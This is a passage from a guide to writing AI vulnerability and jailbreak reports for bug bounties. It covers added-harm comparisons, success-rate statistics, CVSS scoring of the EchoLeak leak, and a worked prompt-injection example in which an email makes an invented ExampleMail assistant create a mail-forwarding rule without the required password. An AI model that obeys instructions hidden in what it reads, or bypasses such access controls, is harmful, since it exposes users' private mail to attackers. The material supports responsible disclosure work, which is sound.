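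Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly lets researchers tell other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which had restricted access to Fable 5 after the Amazon report. It may also be that security researchers already expect to publish, while biologists have more reason to keep a dangerous method secret. Researchers who want to publish should read the agreement before they apply, because they cannot easily withdraw a finding once they submit it.

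### Naming the rule and the victim

The report should quote the exact wording of the rule that the model broke, name the document it comes from and give the date the researcher read it. Citing a written ban on helping someone make a poison leaves less room for dispute than saying "the model gave unsafe advice", because people can disagree about what "unsafe" means.

The researcher should also check the rule's exceptions. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. A model that explains a famous poisoning to a history student may therefore have broken no rule. If one of these exceptions could apply, the researcher needs to explain in the report why the output went beyond it.

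The researcher should explain who would be harmed and how. With a jailbreak, the victim is usually someone other than the user, such as a person the attacker wants to poison. The researcher should also describe what the attacker would still need after reading the model's answer. If that includes a laboratory and years of training, the answer may contribute little to the harm.

### Comparing the output with what is already available

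A model's answer can be alarming and still give an attacker nothing new. The added-harm comparison tests for this by checking the answer against what the same person could get from a search engine, an ordinary tool or another model.

Anthropic made this comparison the first step in a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores four things:

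- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as "Informational". Otherwise the four scores combine into a level from 1 to 4. Anthropic can raise the level if it thinks the formula understates the risk, but cannot lower it.

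The score of a harmful output depends on when the model produces it. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given attackers a real advantage. Today the same output scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

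Comparing a model's output with that of weaker models can change the assessment of a report, as in the case of Amazon's report on Fable 5. Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded on 12 June by imposing export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

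Anthropic ran those tests on its own product and had a strong interest in the result. A researcher can avoid depending on the vendor's comparison by including one in the report:

1. Ask the question in a clean chat without the jailbreak, and save the refusal.
2. Spend a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, looking for the answer with a search engine.
3. Put the question to one or two older models that anyone can use.
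4. Ask it again with the jailbreak.
5. Have someone who knows the subject judge which answer is most accurate and specific, without telling them where each came from.

The last step matters because a fluent answer may be wrong. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that the jailbreaks cut Haiku 4.5's performance by about a third on average, but that the most advanced ones barely affected the most capable models. A reviewer therefore has good reason to doubt an answer from a small jailbroken model, and less reason to doubt one from a leading model.

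Researchers documenting weapons-related output should not collect dangerous answers from several places just to complete a bug report. If the programme provides the vendor's own questions, they should use those. Otherwise, they should stop at the first sign of real detail, redact the specifics and offer to let the vendor's experts finish the comparison.

A search engine can also be an inadequate comparison, because a model can combine information from the pages a search returns and help a person work out why an attempt failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons. The comparison should therefore cover the whole conversation, not just the first answer.

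If several companies' models all give the same dangerous help, each company can compare its model with its rivals' and truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, so none has a reason to fix it. A researcher who finds this should report the shared weakness to every company affected and explain what the models collectively add beyond older tools.

Anthropic's scale is a draft and covers only cybersecurity. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this system also uses capability gains, scope and ease of deployment as criteria, so a bug report that covers these should be useful under either system.

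### Showing breadth

One forbidden answer is weak evidence, because vendors already know that their safeguards sometimes fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons. In November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 5.7%, someone who made 12 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

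A researcher can show how broadly a vulnerability applies by choosing ten forbidden questions on different topics in advance, using the same method on each, and reporting the failures as well as the successes. The choice of topics affects how impressive the result is, because a vendor may learn less from ten successes on easy topics than from two on a well-defended one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

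A jailbreak that works only in the researcher's own account may depend on saved memories or custom instructions that loosen the assistant's behaviour. The researcher should repeat the test in a clean chat from a newly created account, if the vendor's rules allow a second one. If the jailbreak works there too, the test also shows that an attacker could start again with a new account after a ban.

### Three examples

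The same questions have very different answers for a model that swears, the novelist's jailbreak for getting poison-making instructions, and a shop's support assistant that a customer persuades to promise a refund.

| | Rude language | Poison instructions | Refund promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | The vendor's rule on tone | The vendor's ban on weapons help | The shop's refund rules |
| Who is harmed | Nobody, if the user asked for it | The person poisoned | The shop |
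| What the output adds | Nothing | Little or a lot, depending on the detail | Money that the normal returns process would refuse |
| How to show breadth | More swearing would not help | Other forbidden topics, clean chats | Several test accounts and orders |

OpenAI explicitly excludes rude language, and better evidence would not change that. The finding becomes more serious only if an attacker can make the assistant insult other people, such as the shop's other customers. In that case, the report should focus on how the attacker reached those people and mention the swearing as the visible result.

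The poison instructions do not belong in OpenAI's public safety bounty either. If they only repeat what is in a library book, the search-engine exclusion applies. If they are expert and detailed, the finding may be serious, but the paid programmes concentrate on biology, so a chemical poison may not qualify. In that case, the researcher should write to the vendor's safety team, describe the problem in general terms and ask for a secure way to send the details. Posting the method publicly could help a poisoner before the vendor fixes it. It is safer to get permission before testing, because asking for such instructions may itself break the vendor's terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also warn that the usual legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

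The refund is the easiest of these to turn into an acceptable report, even though the text looks the least dangerous. The report should go to the shop, which set the rules and pays the money. The best evidence is again the payment record. If the assistant promised a refund but no money moved, the reporter should say so and ask whether the shop honours promises made in chat, because the impact depends on the answer. Engineers can also fix the problem with one specific change, which is to make the payment system check each order against the refund rules, whatever the assistant has agreed to.

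An honest customer could also lose money if the assistant wrongly says a sale item is refundable and they buy it for that reason. Because no attacker is involved, a complaint to the shop is more likely to work than a vulnerability report.

### Material that is illegal to hold

The usual advice about saving evidence does not apply to child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues warn that merely possessing it, or submitting it as documentation, may be a crime, even if the images are AI-generated. They describe these as strict liability offences, meaning a person can be guilty without intending any harm, so good intentions may not protect a researcher who attaches a screenshot of such material to a bug report.

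Few of the 12 reporting systems compared in the FLARE-AI paper give any guidance on illegal content. FLARE-AI, the paper's own reporting form, asks about such content at the start and directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Google's bounty program sends researchers to the company's form for reporting illegal content.

A researcher who comes across child sexual abuse material by accident should stop testing at once. They should not try to reproduce the output, take screenshots, or send it to a colleague or the vendor. They should report it to the authority or hotline that handles these cases in their country, such as the CyberTipline in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. Laws differ between countries, so they should also ask a lawyer what to do about anything already saved on their device and what they may tell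 the vendor. Nobody should deliberately test whether a model will produce this material without explicit legal authority.

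## Measuring how often an attack works and how severe it is

Suppose a researcher gets an assistant to forward a victim's email once, and the vendor's reviewer then tries the same attack five times without success. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, and one that works 30% of the time has a 17% chance. One success proves that the leak can happen, but it doesn't show whether the attack threatens every user or almost never works.

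OpenAI's safety bounty accepts attacks that hijack a victim's agent only if they are "reproducible at least 50% of the time". It doesn't specify how many attempts to make, so the researcher has to make enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for the result.

### Running the trials

Researchers often try many wordings before they find one that works, and they should finish this search before they start counting successes. Suppose someone tests ten wordings 20 times each, and every wording really works half the time. There is a 19% chance that at least one will succeed 15 times or more by luck. The researcher should therefore pick the best wording, test it in a new set of attempts and calculate the success rate from that set alone.

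Before starting the new set of attempts, the researcher should write down how many they will make and what will count as a success. For the calendar attack, an attempt could count as a success if the marker record from the victim's mailbox reaches the attacker's inbox within ten minutes of the victim's request. If the assistant drafts the email but does not send it, the attempt has failed. A researcher who has not set the criterion in advance may be tempted to count such near misses as successes.

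Each attempt needs a fresh session. A model reads the earlier messages in a chat, so one success can make the next more likely, and 20 attempts in a single chat may provide little more evidence than one. The researcher should also delete the previous invitation and anything the assistant saved to its memory.

Every attempt counts toward the success rate, including those in which the assistant refused or asked for a confirmation that the victim did not give. If the service crashed before the assistant read the invitation, the researcher can give the rate both with and without that attempt. Stopping as soon as the rate looks high distorts the result, so the researcher should complete the planned number of attempts.

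The log should give the model, version, mode, access route and date for each attempt, because an attack that works in one setup may fail in another. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through Anthropic's website, an API and other companies' products, such as Cursor. If the reporting form has no fields for these details, they belong in the body of the report. If the success rate suddenly drops partway through the trials, the vendor may have changed the product, and the researcher should report the results from before and after the drop separately.

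### How much 20 attempts can prove

A success rate from a small number of attempts is only an estimate. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If researchers calculated such a range for many experiments, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, the two ends of the range are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

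With 14 successes in 20 attempts, *p* is 0.7 and the formula gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 8 in 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 14 in 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 15 in 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 28 in 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |

Fourteen successes in 20 attempts do not rule out a true success rate below half, but 15 do. An attack with a true rate of 50% has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least 14 times in 20, and about a 2% chance of succeeding at least 15 times. More attempts also narrow the range of plausible rates, so 28 successes in 40 rule out a rate below half even though the observed rate is still 70%. A researcher who gets 14 in 20 should plan a new set of 40 attempts and report both sets, because adding attempts one at a time until the range is entirely above 50%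 would be another way of stopping at a lucky moment.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. For one success in one attempt, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, even though a single success can't prove that the attack never fails.

OpenAI does not mention intervals in its rule, and its reviewers may well accept 14 in 20. The interval is still useful because the reviewers are likely to run the attack themselves. If the true success rate is 50%, a reviewer who makes ten attempts will get fewer than five successes 38% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, the chance falls to 5%.

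### The objection to a threshold

An attack well below OpenAI's threshold can still be dangerous. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Invitations cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker could send one to each of 1,000 people and expect to steal email from about 100 of them.

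The 65% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. A filter that recognises the wording may block all ten invitations, and a victim who receives ten strange invitations may become suspicious. A researcher should therefore test the whole series instead of relying on the calculation. They could treat ten invitations to one test account as a single attempt and count a success if any of them leaks the marker. OpenAI has not stated whether it would accept such a series under its 50% rule, so the report should also give the rate per invitation.

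The best argument for a threshold is the extra work that unreliable attacks create for the vendor, rather than the risk to victims. If an attack worked half the time before a fix, five failures in a row afterward are good evidence that the fix works, because the unfixed attack would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time. If the attack worked 10% of the time, an engineer would need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. An automated test that repeats the attack would reduce this work, so a researcher whose attack rarely works can help by offering one.

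### How CVSS produces a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System turns a description of a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns the standard. The main result, the base score, covers the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. In version 3.1, the scorer chooses a value for each of eight metrics.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values and weights |
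|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker has to act | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
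| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches a component with separate access controls | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

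If the scope changes, the weights for Privileges Required rise to 0.68 for Low and 0.5 for High.

*CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), splits the base score calculation into two parts. The exploitability part is 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI. If the scope is unchanged, the impact part is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], and the base score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

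A changed scope raises the score. If the starting value for impact is *x*, the impact part becomes 7.52(x − 0.029) − 3.25(x − 0.02)¹⁵, and the formula multiplies the sum of the two parts by 1.08 before rounding.

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

### One leak scored three ways

The theft of the same email can receive three different ratings, depending on how the attack works. In each case below, the attacker works over the internet, needs no account and can read highly sensitive data. Scorers write their choices as a vector, a string of abbreviations that lets other people check the calculation. All three vectors start with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N and end with A:N, so the table gives only the metrics in between.

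| How the leak works | Middle of the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The victim has to click a link | UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:N | 6.5, Medium |
| The victim does not have to act | UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N | 7.5, High |
| The victim does not have to act, the attack crosses into another component, and the attacker can make limited changes | UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L | 9.3, Critical |

For the leak with no click, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887 and impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The total is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. If the victim has to click, exploitability falls to 2.835 and the total to 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.

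For the highest score, the starting value for impact is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.6568, because the attacker can also change some data. The changed-scope formula turns this into an impact of 4.717. Adding 3.887 and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.293, or 9.3 after rounding.

Microsoft's published score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, the Copilot email leak, has this vector. NVD's lower score, as recorded in GCVE's copy of the record, has the same vector as the no-click leak in the table. Microsoft and NVD therefore disagreed on only two of the eight metrics: whether the attack crossed into another component and whether it let the attacker change anything.

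A changed scope alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, which is still High. EchoLeak reached Critical only because Microsoft also rated the impact on integrity as Low rather than None. If Microsoft had counted the victim's ordinary question to Copilot as user interaction, the score would have been 8.2. A researcher should explain any metric that a reviewer could reasonably dispute, especially if it changes the rating.

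A vendor can adjust the base score for circumstances that change over time, such as whether a fix exists. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists an adjusted score of 8.1 for another Copilot leak with the same vector as EchoLeak. The adjustment reflects that Microsoft had released a fix and recorded no proven exploit code. A researcher reporting an unfixed flaw normally needs only the base score.

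#### Attacks that work only sometimes

The success rate can affect severity through Attack Complexity. FIRST's definition of Low requires that an attacker "can expect repeatable success", while High means that success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control. Changing Low to High would reduce the three scores in the table to 5.3, 5.9 and 7.5.

FIRST does not specify what success rate counts as "repeatable". An attack that works 15 times in 20 without special preparation probably qualifies as Low. An attack that works 10% of the time is harder to classify, because the attacker cannot control which tokens the model picks but can easily try again. The researcher can propose a value but should report the measured rate beside it so that the reviewer can choose differently.

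#### How much data the attacker can choose

The Confidentiality rating also needs evidence. It is High if the attacker gets everything in the affected component, or if the leaked information alone causes direct and serious harm. It is Low if the attacker gets only some restricted information and cannot choose which. If the calendar attack leaked a few random subject lines, the no-click score would be 5.3 instead of 7.5. A test in which the attacker retrieves a marker of their choice from several would support the higher score.

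### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 drops Scope, which caused the largest part of the disagreement over EchoLeak. According to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, scorers rate the harm to the vulnerable system separately from the harm to other systems. For the calendar attack, they might treat the assistant as the vulnerable system and the mailbox as another system.

Scorers do not always find this easier. In a forum post for the software project XWiki, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, someone already using CVSS 4.0 reported having "a hard time understanding" how to fill in the ratings for other systems.

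The User Interaction metric now distinguishes passive from active interaction. The Eclipse Foundation describes passive interaction as involuntary. Asking an assistant about today's meetings seems to count as passive, since the user does not knowingly take part in the attack. Clicking through a warning would be closer to active interaction.

CVSS version 4 also adds a metric called Attack Requirements. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* explains that it applies when an attack depends on specific conditions in the target. A calendar that shows invitations from strangers might be such a condition. Under version 3.1, scorers assume that the product has the vulnerable setting, so the setting does not lower the base score.

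Vendors may use either version, and scores from the two are not directly comparable. The researcher should use the version named in the vendor's policy and include the vector.

### Where CVSS fits AI harms badly

A jailbreak that produces poison-making instructions scores 0.0 under CVSS if it does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easy it is to use. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that NVD staff do not score vectors with no such impact, because a flaw without any does not belong in the CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. A zero therefore means that the harm falls outside what CVSS measures, and a vendor should not treat it as proof that the output is harmless.

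In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) separates AI security findings from AI safety findings. CVSS works well if an injected prompt makes a support chatbot reveal another customer's order, because the attacker has read private data. If a model produces hateful language, the damage depends on who sees it. Barlow contrasts such language in marketing for a children's book with the same words on an internal page.

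Barlow proposes that each vendor define severity by the type of harm, the audience, the real-world exposure and the vendor's own worst-case outcomes. She would also reward repeatability, but would not pay more just because a jailbreak was clever. She writes for Intigriti, which sells bounty services and designs such severity tables with its customers, so the company benefits if vendors accept her argument. Her example of hateful language is still convincing, because none of the eight CVSS metrics covers who read it. However, if each vendor has its own table, researchers cannot compare ratings between vendors, and that comparison is one of the main benefits of a common standard.

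CVSS can also miss differences between unauthorised actions. Turning on a lamp and opening a window might both count as limited changes to a smart home, but only the second could help a burglar. Version 4.0 has an optional Safety metric for predictable human injury, but Barlow points out that it covers injury from exploiting a technical flaw, not harmful model output in general. FIRST excludes financial losses and threats to life or property from the scope of version 3.1 and expects organisations to consider them separately.

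A CVSS score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. NVD states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". For example, EchoLeak and the Copilot leak that STAR Labs lists have identical CVSS vectors, but the published estimates of the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days are about 7% for EchoLeak and 0.5% for the Copilot leak. These estimates may date from different months.

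Vendors already use other scales for some of these harms. Microsoft has its own severity classification for AI flaws, and Ferreira describes the Frontier Model Forum's proposed jailbreak ratings as "CVSS-style".

### OWASP's proposal for agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). A page for an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, calls traditional scoring systems "insufficient" for AI. The current version dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

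Version 0.8 of AIVSS still starts from CVSS. The security company Spektion explains that AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score with an agentic risk score, a threat multiplier and a factor for mitigations. OWASP treats an agent as a "force multiplier", meaning that an ordinary flaw can do more damage when an agent can act on it. The scorer rates ten factors that can amplify the risk in this way. For the calendar attack, a scorer could therefore use AIVSS to distinguish an assistant that only reads a mailbox from an agent that also controls payments and runs unattended.

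OWASP also lists ten core risks for agents, ordered from most to least severe based on expert assessments. Tool misuse comes first and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last, although prompt injection often causes tool misuse. This order is consistent with judging a flaw by what the agent does rather than how the attacker influenced it.

OWASP acknowledges a statistical weakness in the system. Ratings such as none, partial and full put risks in order, but the steps between them may not be equally large. Once a scorer turns the ratings into numbers and combines them, two partial risks may count the same as one full risk, even if the full risk is far more dangerous. CVSS has a similar problem, though FIRST adjusted its formula to match experts' ratings of real vulnerabilities.

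AIVSS focuses on agents, so it is of little use for a jailbreak that only produces text. Researchers can leave it out unless the vendor asks for it, because a reviewer who has never used it would have to learn a second scale before checking the claim.

### Why inflated scores backfire

A higher rating usually means a larger bounty, so researchers have an incentive to choose the worst value for every metric. But the vendor decides the final rating, and the vector makes exaggeration easy to spot. If a researcher claims 9.3 with no user interaction and the steps include a click, the reviewer has reason to doubt the rest of the report.

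FIRST tells scorers to limit impact to "a reasonable, final outcome" that they are confident an attacker can achieve. They should also count only what the attacker gained from the flaw. If the attacker could already read the calendar and the flaw lets them edit it, the score should include the impact on integrity but not on confidentiality.

Using harmless test data does not have to lower the score, because the base score reflects a reasonable worst case. Reading a marker record can justify a High rating for confidentiality impact if the same controls protect real customers' mail.

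Leaving out details is not a reliable way to get a higher score, because a reviewer at triage has no confirmation that the flaw is real and can close a vague report. NVD assumes the worst when a vendor publishes a vulnerability without details, and gives a flaw with no details at all a 10.0, but in those cases the vendor has already confirmed the flaw.

A few tenths of a point in a CVSS score are rarely worth arguing over. FIRST's group accepted deviations of up to 0.5 from the severity level experts had intended when it designed the version 3.1 formula, so a flaw they considered High could score as much as 9.3. If a researcher and a reviewer disagree by more than 0.5, they should compare their vectors and discuss the metric that differs. A new test may settle the disagreement, for example by showing whether the attack still works when the victim never clicks.

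## Writing the report, with a worked example

The report must present the evidence, the number of successes and the severity in a way that a reviewer can check quickly. In May 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects for over 180 million developers, announced stricter standards for reports after a sharp rise in submissions that showed no real security impact. Some had no proof of concept, and others described attacks that proved unworkable when examined.

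### GitHub's criteria

GitHub now judges whether a report is complete by three criteria:

- It includes a working proof of concept that demonstrates real exploitation and a concrete security impact.
- The researcher has read the programme's scope and its list of ineligible findings.
- The researcher has checked the output of any tool, including an AI model, before submitting it.

GitHub closes reports of findings on the ineligible list as Not Applicable, and the researcher loses five reputation points on HackerOne. GitHub doesn't object to AI tools, but it holds the human researcher accountable for the report's accuracy. HackerOne has added a similar rule to its code of conduct, according to its *Navigating the AI Wave*.

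GitHub wants the report to have only three parts: a short summary, clear steps to reproduce the flaw with supporting evidence, and an impact statement explaining what an attacker can actually achieve.

A report that says "this could lead to…" without showing that it does is incomplete under these rules. One reason is that an otherwise critical flaw sometimes has very little impact because another component mitigates it, as GitHub explains in its bounty FAQ. A researcher who hasn't demonstrated the impact doesn't know whether something blocks the next step. For example, a hijacked assistant might try to forward a user's mail, but the mail system might refuse without a password.

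HackerOne is more relaxed about the phrase. The model impact statement in its *Quality Reports* ends with "This could lead to session hijacking, phishing, or other attacks." That example is about cross-site scripting, a familiar web flaw that runs an attacker's code in other people's browsers, so reviewers already know what can follow. Google's *Write down the attack scenario* also treats the risk from cross-site scripting on Google's main site as clear, but it describes reviewers struggling for a long time with a report that the company's login software departed from one part of a 300-page specification.

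Prompt injection is more like the login report, because the harm depends on what the particular assistant can do. A researcher reporting an AI flaw should therefore meet GitHub's standard even if the vendor's rules are looser.

Weak reports also hurt researchers more than they used to. Since 27 July, GitHub (2026) has limited how many reports a researcher without a track record can submit. GitHub says HackerOne's platform gives such researchers up to four initial submissions. GitHub's public bounty now pays fixed amounts, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. A report that shows no significant impact but still leads to a fix earns GitHub merchandise instead of money.

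### What reporting forms ask for

A researcher cannot rely on the vendor's form to cover everything the reviewer needs. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms range from 7 fields (OpenAI's, on Bugcrowd) to 53 (one run by the research organisation MITRE). Most have no separate field for details that developers need, such as the model's version. Longpre and colleagues also found that recipients want to know whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include this question.

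The 49 experts they consulted, from 32 organisations, disagreed about how much a form should demand. Researchers wanted short forms, and the people who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI, the open-source form that came out of this work, tries to satisfy both by starting with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

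Answering yes to the third question ends the submission. The other two answers determine which questions the researcher sees next. If an attacker could use the flaw but it has not yet hurt anyone, the researcher sees questions about the attacker but none about past harm.

The longest version of the form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory: the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, the kinds of impact, a description and the time. Steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files and success rates are all optional. This makes sense for a form that ordinary users may also fill in, but GitHub would consider a report with only the compulsory fields incomplete.

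FLARE-AI can also send one report to several vendors and coordinators at once, which would suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether the form leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination than existing systems. Security researchers who used early versions to report flaws they had found pointed out confusing terms and missing options, but their feedback cannot show how vendors would respond to the finished reports.

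### A weak report

Suppose an invented email service, ExampleMail, has an assistant that can read a user's mail and change their settings. A researcher discovers that a hostile message can make the assistant create a forwarding rule, which sends a copy of the victim's new mail to the attacker. The researcher submits this:

> **Critical prompt injection in ExampleMail AI**
>
> An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and ExampleMail's assistant will obey them instead of its own rules. This could lead to full account takeover, massive data breaches and reputational damage. The attached screenshot shows the assistant confirming that it has set up forwarding.

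All of this may be true, but the reviewer cannot tell whether the rule exists or the assistant only claimed to have created it. The report also leaves out who sent the message, what the victim asked for, whether the victim approved the rule and whether any mail reached the attacker. The most important fact, the forwarding, comes last, so a reviewer whose programme excludes prompt injection might stop reading before reaching it.

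The bounty platform Bugcrowd compares reporting a flaw without showing its impact to telling a guarded facility that its fence has a hole big enough for a hand. The hole should not be there, but the guards may not care unless someone can reach through it and unlock a gate. Bugcrowd marks a report as "Not Reproducible" if the researcher cannot demonstrate or clearly explain the risk, so a researcher who gets that label may need to explain the impact better, as well as the steps to reproduce the flaw.

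### The same finding as a strong report

The researcher runs more tests, using only their own accounts, and rewrites the report. The hostile message itself goes in an attachment.

> **Title:** A stranger's email makes the ExampleMail assistant forward the victim's mail to the stranger
>
> **Summary:** When a user asks for a summary of unread mail, an instruction in one message makes the assistant create a forwarding rule. The attacker then receives a copy of all new mail.
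>
> **Tested on:** ExampleMail web app, assistant version 4.2, default settings, from the UK, 9–11 November 2026.
>
> **Attacker's starting position:** The attacker has an ordinary email account and knows the victim's address. They have no access to the victim's account and are not in the victim's contacts.
>
> **Steps to reproduce:**
>
> 1. Put your own test address in the attached message and send it to the victim's test account.
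> 2. As the victim, open a new chat with the assistant and ask for a summary of unread mail.
> 3. Open the forwarding settings. A new rule sends copies to your test address.
> 4. Send the victim another message from a third account. A copy arrives at your test address.
>
> **Victim's steps:** The victim performs only step 2, which is normal use. They click no links, and no approval screen appears.
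>
> **Boundary crossed:** According to ExampleMail's security page, only the account holder can set up forwarding, and the settings page requires the account password. The assistant added the rule without the password.
>
> **Evidence:** Screenshots of the forwarding settings before and after the attack; the activity log, with the rule's creation at 14:02; the copy that reached the attacker at 14:09, containing a random marker; an uncut recording of all four steps.
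>
> **Success rate:** 17 of 20 attempts (95% interval: 64% to 95%), each in a new chat after deleting the previous message and rule. An attempt succeeded if a marker message reached the attacker within ten minutes. The assistant ignored the instruction twice and asked for confirmation once. In 20 more attempts with a harmless message instead, it created no rule.
>
> **Impact:** One email gives the attacker a copy of everything the victim receives until someone deletes the rule. Copies were still arriving two days later, after the victim had logged out. One contained a password-reset link for a dummy account on the researcher's own test website, and the attacker used it to take over that account.
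>
> **Limits:** The attacker does not get mail that arrived before the rule existed. A victim who opens the forwarding settings can see the rule and delete it. The phone app and business accounts are untested.
>
> **Suggested fix:** Require the account password before the assistant can add a forwarding address, as the settings page already does.
>
> **Disclosure:** Nobody outside ExampleMail has this report. The researcher would like to publish after the fix.

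The parts of this report can serve as a template for other flaws.

| Part | What to write | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Who can do what to whom | Whether the flaw harms someone other than the user who triggers it |
| Starting position | The access and knowledge the attacker already has | Whether the attacker gains anything new |
| Victim's steps | Every action the victim takes, and which are normal use | How easily a real victim could trigger the attack |
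| Boundary crossed | The promise or control that failed, and where the vendor states it | Why this is a security flaw |
| Evidence | Records from the affected system, with times | Whether the action really happened |
| Success rate | Successes, attempts and the definition of success | How many attempts a fair check needs |
| Impact | What the attacker had at the end of the test | How urgent the fix is |
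| Limits | Anything untested, and anything that reduces the harm | Which claims the evidence does not cover |
| Suggested fix | One specific change | Which engineers need to act |

HackerOne likewise calls the title "XSS in web app" weak and prefers one that states where the script is stored and when it runs. The ExampleMail title leaves out prompt injection because the technique matters less to the reviewer than the stolen mail. If the form asks for a category, the researcher can name the technique there.

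Writing down the attacker's starting position sometimes shows that there is no flaw. Google gives the example of a report claiming a vulnerability in every extension for its Chrome browser. The attacker had to edit the extension's files on the victim's computer, but anyone who can do that could install malware instead. The ExampleMail report would have the same problem if the attacker had to be logged in to the victim's mailbox, because they could then create the rule themselves.

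The password check is probably the most persuasive detail in the report. Without it, ExampleMail could reply that the assistant is supposed to manage forwarding rules and did so. The check shows that the company already considers forwarding sensitive enough to protect, and that the assistant bypasses that protection. It also makes the fix obvious. Some vendors, including GitHub, hold users responsible for content they choose to give an AI tool, so it helps that the victim did nothing to invite the message.

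A reviewer can use the success rate to interpret a failed attempt. If the attack really works 85% of the time, it will fail twice in a row only about 2% of the time, so a reviewer who sees two failures should check the setup before closing the report.

The impact statement has to persuade people who were not involved in triage. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Reports* points out that the security team will share the report internally and will probably have to convince developers to spend time on a fix. A developer who reads only the impact paragraph of the ExampleMail report still learns what the attacker gets and for how long.

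That paragraph also replaces the weak report's "could lead to full account takeover" with a test result. The extra test took one password reset on a website the researcher controlled. It shows that the attacker can take over an account whose reset links go to the victim's address, though a second login step might prevent this. The researcher does not claim that the attacker can take over the ExampleMail account itself, because the researcher never did so.

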